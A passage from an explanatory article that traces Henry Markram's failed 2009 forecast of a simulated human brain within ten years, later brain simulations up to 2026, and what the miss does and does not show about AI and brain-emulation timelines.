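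Markram said his remarks were "more vision statements of what we would like to do", while the grants set out specific milestones that independent scientists reviewed. It is fair to judge Blue Brain's research by those milestones, and it did much better against them than against the ten-year claim. But the TED audience had no way to know that the date was only a vision, and Markram renewed the promise, with another ten-year deadline, as head of the Human Brain Project.

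In 2019, Markram gave Yong his last explanation, that he had never meant the simulation to do much of anything. Even if one accepts this despite his earlier remarks about a talking computer, it explains only why he didn't produce a brain that speaks. He had still promised the TED audience a detailed model of the human brain.

### Blue Brain's last model and its successor

Blue Brain closed in December 2024, at the start of the period in which Markram had expected a simulation of the mouse brain. By 2020 it had released more than 31,000 model neurons, over a million experimental recordings and more than 120 collections of open-source software. The non-profit Open Brain Institute has since taken up this work and offers the models and tools to researchers through an online platform.

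The project's most ambitious rat model was published in January 2026 in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues). It simulates 4.2 million detailed neurons, about 140 times as many as the 2015 circuit, with 13.2 billion synapses. The model covers eight neighbouring areas of the cortex that handle touch and, unlike the earlier circuit, includes longer connections between areas. The rest of the brain is missing, so the team replaced its input with artificial noise and adjusted ten numbers until the neurons fired at realistic rates. With those settings, the model reproduced results from five published experiments, two of which the team had also used for calibration. The team released its simulation software and a seven-column part of the model.

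Isbister and colleagues also tested how much the wiring matters. Their standard version of the model connected neighbouring cells where their branches overlapped. A second version used rules from electron microscope images of mouse cortex, which show that some inhibitory neurons connect mainly to particular targets. In this version, inhibitory cells were more strongly inhibited, and the response to a stimulus grew in the upper layers and shrank in the deeper ones. This supports Seung's objection, because correcting the connections between realistic neurons changed the results.

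Another team has since simulated a larger piece of brain at this level of detail. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million biologically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons, and the simulation leaves out everything beneath the cortex.

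### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that the model ran 120 times slower than a real brain, so simulating about five minutes of activity took roughly ten hours. The team based the wiring on an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan is far too coarse to show individual neurons, so the connections between them were guesses. The neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain.

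In September 2026, Feng and colleagues went further, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, an exaflop-class Chinese supercomputer of the kind Markram had wanted. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter in an MRI scan. They estimated how strongly the blocks connect from a second kind of scan, which follows the diffusion of water along nerve fibres. Within these limits, the software drew each synapse's strength and delay at random. To save memory, it can discard a synapse and regenerate it from the same random seed when a spike arrives.

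The main part of the calculation took about 2,900 seconds, and the computer sustained 24 million billion operations a second. Unlike Fudan's ratio, these figures do not measure how fast the simulated brain ran. Each neuron in the model is simple, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. The synapses never change, so the simulated brain could not learn to speak. Feng and colleagues fixed them because they thought there was too little evidence to model plasticity across a whole brain. Their simulations of a normal brain and one with epilepsy showed different firing patterns, which may help researchers study the disease.

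Smaller models can have more realistic wiring. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) represents each area in one hemisphere of the human cortex by a small patch. Together the patches have 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses, about 12,000 per neuron. Its creators used rules from other species where human data were missing. The model matched some features of resting brain activity after they strengthened the connections between areas. A 2024 Berkeley model of the fruit fly brain has even more realistic wiring because it uses the fly's actual connectome of about 140,000 neurons. According to Schons, it reproduced how a fly's brain responds to sugar and controls feeding, though the team had to silence most of the simulated brain to do so.

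| Simulation | Neurons | Model of each neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat circuit, 2015 | 31,000 | Detailed | Statistical rules for contacts between branches |
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | 140,000 | Simplified | Connectome of a fly |
| Human cortex patches, 2024 | 3.5 million | Simplified | Human brain scans, gaps filled from other species |
| Rat touch cortex, 2026 | 4.2 million | Detailed | Overlapping branches, plus data on links between areas |
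| Fudan human-scale model, 2024 | 86 billion | Simplified | MRI scan |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | Simplified | MRI and diffusion scans, with random synapses |

Researchers lack data on the activity of living neurons as well as on their connections. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* notes that nobody has recorded the activity of a whole brain at single-cell resolution in any organism. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its neurons for a few minutes.

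A new project at Stanford University avoids this problem because it will train an AI model on recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that scientists there plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. They will use functional MRI, which measures blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Markram wanted to build simulated neurons and see what activity emerged, whereas the Stanford team will use the model to find patterns in recorded activity. Such a model might predict how a person's brain responds to a picture without containing any simulated neurons, so its success would not fulfil the ten-year claim.

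### The three readings in 2019 and 2026

The most lenient reading of Markram's claim requires only as many neurons as a human brain has, and other researchers met that standard before the deadline. In 2012 Modha's group at IBM reported a simulation of about 500 billion very simple units, which ran some 1,500 times slower than real time. Blue Brain had not built anything of that size by July 2019, though Chinese teams have done so since. Markram can hardly take credit for any of these simulations, because he had dismissed this kind of model when he attacked Modha's cat-scale simulation.

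Markram's words best fit a prediction of a biologically detailed model of the whole human brain, and that prediction failed by a very wide margin. By the 2019 deadline, Blue Brain had published a circuit with one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. The region of 2 million neurons that Markram described in 2020 would have improved this to one for every 43,000. By December 2026, the best ratio was one for every 9,600, in the mouse cortex simulation, and no one had produced a detailed model of even a whole mouse brain.

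No simulated brain spoke at TED in 2019, and none can hold a conversation now. A language model could supply the words for a hologram today, but it would not be the simulated brain Markram promised because, as Schons points out, language models do not process information with the brain's architecture.

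## How the talk has been used in arguments about forecasts

Writers began citing Markram's ten-year forecast as evidence long before the ten years were up. In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil cited it as more optimistic than his own forecast, which put the reverse-engineering of the brain in the late 2020s. That August Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence, and a press report attributed the shorter forecast to him. In *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, a Wired story that Gizmodo reprinted, Ganapati wrote that simulating the brain "may be only a decade away", without mentioning Markram. The science writer John Rennie (2010) quoted Wired's opening sentence on 17 August in *How to Build a Brain Wrong*, but with the words "just two decades away". Wired had probably corrected its text while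 Gizmodo's copy kept the error.

The biologist PZ Myers attacked the ten-year claim in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, but he mainly objected to a calculation by Kurzweil in the same story. Kurzweil reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million. He estimated that half of that concerns the brain, which makes roughly a million lines of code. Myers answered that the genome is data and not a program. A brain grows through interactions among its cells and with its surroundings, so deriving it from the genome would require simulating its whole development.

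Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, and that he had used the genome only to argue that the brain is less complex than people think. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) wrote "I don't care" about the date. He objected that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning. This objection applies less to Markram, who could count the neurons he had simulated and those he still needed. But that count measures the size of a model, and Markram had no better measure of understanding than Kurzweil did.

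A reader calling himself Brain 2045 then cited Markram's ten-year forecast in a comment under Myers's post. He described Markram as "a man who probably knows something about the complexity of the brain", and treated that expertise as the reason to believe a short timeline. John Horgan used the same forecast to argue for skepticism in his Scientific American reply to Sejnowski. He compared it with the old prophecies of Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, and saw no reason to believe any of them yet.

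Novella, who had done the arithmetic on Markram's claim, reviewed the dispute in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He explained why faster tools do not always bring a goal closer. The last tenth of the human genome was no harder to decode than the first, so better machines finished the job early. In speech recognition, each gain in accuracy had taken more effort than the one before, and he expected work on the brain to be more like that. He thought artificial brains would come eventually but would not guess when. Trained neural networks soon made speech recognition far more accurate, which weakens his example and shows that an apparent plateau can mislead sceptics too.

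### The anniversary and the film

In *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, Ed Yong conceded that it might be "churlish to single out any one failed prediction" when science is full of them, and that science writers joke that breakthroughs are always five to ten years away. He returned to Markram's prediction because a great deal of public money was at stake in the Human Brain Project and because the fight over the project exposed deep disagreements about how to study the brain. These are good reasons to care about the forecast, but they don't make it typical, and Yong drew no conclusion from it about AI. He ended with another TED forecast, from 2014, in which Nicholas Negroponte of MIT said that within 30 years people would learn English by swallowing a pill.

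Some retellings attributed parts of the 2009 talk to the Human Brain Project, which did not exist until 2013. Futurism's *This Attempt to Simulate the Human Brain Fell Amazingly Flat* did this with the ten-year claim, and Mind Matters' *Why did the Human Brain Project Crash and Burn?* (2020) did it with the hologram from the talk. Markram made the ten-year promise twice, so anyone using these retellings to count failed forecasts would miss one.

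The filmmaker Noah Hutton was 22 when he saw the talk and decided to film Blue Brain for ten years. His documentary *In Silico* (2020; transcript published by Film Platform) shows how the target date moved. After the Human Brain Project set a new ten-year target, Hutton told an interviewer that he was "six years in to a 15 year film". In 2014 Markram said that people who did not even suspect that a detailed mouse brain was possible within four years had "their heads in the sand", but nobody had built one by 2018. Eilif Muller, a senior Blue Brain scientist, recalled that Markram had promised the brain in ten years if he got enough money, to which Hutton replied, "I don't remember any mention of money in the Ted Talk."

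In a late scene, Markram and his colleagues discuss whether to name 2030 or 2050 as the new date, and someone suggests 2040 as a compromise. Markram says that 2050 "just makes people think beyond the boundaries". If he chose dates for their effect on an audience, they are weak evidence of when he expected to finish.

In his 2021 *Scientific American* essay, *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, Hutton wrote that "flashy presentations and sheer ambition are poor indicators of success" in understanding brains, and that hype relies on "selective amnesia" about earlier promises. He also recalled Markram saying in their first interview that a full simulation would "have a consciousness" and "would speak languages", which contradicts what Markram told Yong in 2019.

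Yves Frégnac (2021) reviewed the film for the journal eNeuro in *How Blue is the Sky?* and found it one-sided, because it concentrates on Markram and Hutton and covers little of the project's scientific achievements. He would have preferred several participants to tell the same story, as in Kurosawa's *Rashomon*. This is a fair criticism of the film as a history of Blue Brain, but it doesn't affect the evidence about the dates, because Markram gives them on camera.

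### Prophecies and moonshots

Frégnac focused more on why the forecast was for ten years. He argued that a deadline that close creates urgency and persuades funders that they will live to see the result. It is also fairly safe for the scientist, because a new technology may solve the problem within ten years, and if none does, the project's leaders can blame a lack of money or cooperation. By then the funders may have spent too much to turn back, so a project of this kind is "doomed to succeed", whatever it delivers. Frégnac reported that Blue Brain's official end date had become 2050.

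He compared the likely disappointment with the one that AI suffered in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and funding fell sharply. The comparison fits the hype, but AI researchers eventually built much of what the field's founders had promised, decades late and largely by training networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. A missed deadline is good evidence against a schedule and some evidence against a method, but much weaker evidence that nobody will reach the goal.

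The economist Gary Smith and the technology analyst Jeffrey Funk used Markram's talk to argue against AI forecasts. In *Why A.I. Moonshots Miss*, which Slate published in May 2021 and The Wire Science reprinted, they listed it with older predictions. A team from Georgetown University and IBM said in 1954 that translation programs would be perfect within three to five years. Simon said in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky said in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. Smith and Funk concluded that such moonshots usually fail and that companies do better with small, useful applications.

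They wrote, loosely, that the Human Brain Project "crashed in 2015", but Markram lost control of it and it continued for eight more years. A bigger problem is that some of their other examples soon stopped being failures. They included humanlike text among the moonshots, and quoted an expert who found it "laughable" that anyone thought Google's DeepMind had solved protein folding. OpenAI released ChatGPT eighteen months later, and two DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Grouping Markram's forecast with these did not help readers tell which forecasts would fail.

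A Wired essay from May 2020 used the talk to make a claim that has held up better. It concluded that after eleven years and $1.3 billion, Markram's simulated brain had "contributed no fundamental insights to the study of intelligence", in a passage excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Using The Human Brain As A Model For Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The later success of AI does not contradict this judgement, because it concerns what the project taught scientists.

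### Does the failure count against AI forecasts?

The case gives some reason to doubt short timelines. Markram was an expert on the cells he proposed to simulate, and the neuroscientist Cori Bargmann calls him "a very brilliant experimentalist" in *In Silico*. He still made a bad forecast, so the expertise of people who run AI laboratories doesn't guarantee that their forecasts are right. He also had projects to fund, as they do. That is a reason to discount a short timeline from someone who is raising money, although it doesn't show that the timeline is wrong.

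Another warning sign is a predicted date that stays just as far away as the years pass, as Markram's simulated brain stayed ten years away. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, have instead moved closer. In the early 2020s the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and her forecast for AGI centred on the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that date no longer looks plausible, and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

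Markram also treated progress on one rat column as progress towards a whole brain. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* cites a similar warning from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who criticised the assumption that narrow AI can easily grow into general intelligence. How far the analogy holds depends on how well researchers can measure progress. Blue Brain had no agreed test of whether a larger circuit was closer to a working brain, whereas AI developers can compare each new model with the last on thousands of tasks. This gives them evidence of progress that Markram lacked, though the improvement may still stop short of general intelligence.

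One argument against drawing a general lesson from Markram's promise is that people chose it as an example because it failed. Suppose someone considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely for scientists' ten-year promises, so their average estimate is 50 percent. If they pick one promise at random and it fails, their estimate should drop to about 33 percent. But a writer looking for a spectacular failure can find one whether most such promises fail or only a few do, so Markram's failure should barely change the estimate.

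Markram also did not state a probability. Someone who gives a project a 10 percent chance has not made a mistake if it fails. He was probably far more confident than that, since he told Hutton in 2014 that there was "no question" it would happen, but nobody can do more than mark his 2009 forecast as a miss.

The failure of old forecasts does not favour long timelines, either. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a dialogue where the roboticist Hans Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. When another character objects that the future is hard to predict, the imaginary Moravec says this sounds like "a fully general counterargument". The objection applies equally to a prediction that AGI is fifty years away. Cotra's forecast seems to have been too late.

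The strongest reason for caution is that Markram was forecasting a simulated brain. He treated that goal and machine intelligence as one, predicting in 2009 that Blue Brain's models would "gradually replace all of AI", because he assumed that machines would become intelligent by copying biology. But the conversational AI that more than a billion people were using by 2026 came from networks trained on huge amounts of text, without a simulated brain. The science historian Matthew Cobb said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as un-brain-like and unable to tell time.

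Neuroscience influenced AI through the first artificial neural networks, which used a very simple picture of the neuron. Researchers disagreed about how much of the brain to copy. In a 2012 debate in Nature for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called the brain a blind alley for AI, while Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, wanted to model its algorithms. Neither position required a detailed copy of the brain's cells.

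Markram's forecast failed in 2019, and anyone who concluded from this that computers would not soon hold a conversation was wrong within four years. Enthusiasts for brain simulation did not expect it either. Sejnowski, who had been hopeful about artificial brains in 2010, wrote in 2023 that something was happening "that was not expected even a few years ago". The remark appears in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

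### Current timelines for emulation and AI

Forecasters now give separate dates for whole brain emulation and AGI. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a convincing emulation of a mouse brain might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s. A human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both estimates are optimistic and assume that researchers first emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons. Schons adds that the costs could be ten times higher, and that the human brain could take 20 to 50 years longer. These dates barely overlap with the range forecast for AGI.

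The gap exists mainly because emulation depends on slow physical work. To copy a particular brain, researchers have to preserve it, slice or expand the tissue, photograph it in enough detail to see each synapse, and work out how the synapses change over time. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of this a great deal, but not the chemistry or the handling of tissue. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and is heading towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost about $86 billion. AI developers don't have to do any of this work, because a trained network only has to do its task well.

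Schons's estimate is also easier to judge than Markram's. It includes a condition, a cost and a margin of error, and the small-brain step will give an early sign of whether the later dates are realistic.

### What a record of forecasts can show

In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) went back to a 2014 book of essays in which leading neuroscientists described what they expected of the coming decade. The book is a fairer sample than a single failure because the writers made their forecasts before they could know how they would turn out. The Allen Institute in Seattle delivered the atlases of the brain's cells and connections that it had planned. The Human Brain Project failed to deliver its simulation, and Mineault recalls the TED hologram as an early sign that Markram had overpromised.

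The two projects worked in the same field over roughly the same ten years, so the length of the forecast period cannot explain the difference. Mineault credits the Allen Institute's success to a detailed roadmap backed by a budget and an organisation. The Human Brain Project also had a budget and an organisation, but it had no way to collect the data its simulation needed, whereas collecting data was the Allen Institute's whole plan. The book is still a small sample, and many contributors were describing projects they ran themselves.

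Forecasts about AI and the brain have failed in both directions, and some have succeeded:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1965 | 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky: a machine with average human intelligence | 1970 | 1973–1978 | Missed |
| Markram: a brain in a computer | 2009 | 2019 | Missed |
| Myers: no program will derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence | 2010 | 2020 | Correct |
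| Allen Institute: atlases of cells and connections | By 2014 | About ten years | Delivered |
| Cotra: AGI | Early 2020s | 2050s | Probably too late |

People remembered most of the forecasts in the table because each illustrated a point, so the proportion of misses means little. A systematic record would log every forecast when it is made, with a probability and a definition of success. Researchers could then check whether events that a forecaster called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. They could also find out whether insiders do better than outsiders, and whether people seeking money set earlier dates than others.

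Forecasters have to define success in advance because it is easy to redefine later. The World Economic Forum's short profile *Henry Markram* credits him with having "completed the 20 year mission" of working out how to build digital copies of the brain. Blue Brain did develop such methods, but in 2009 Markram had promised a simulated human brain within ten years.
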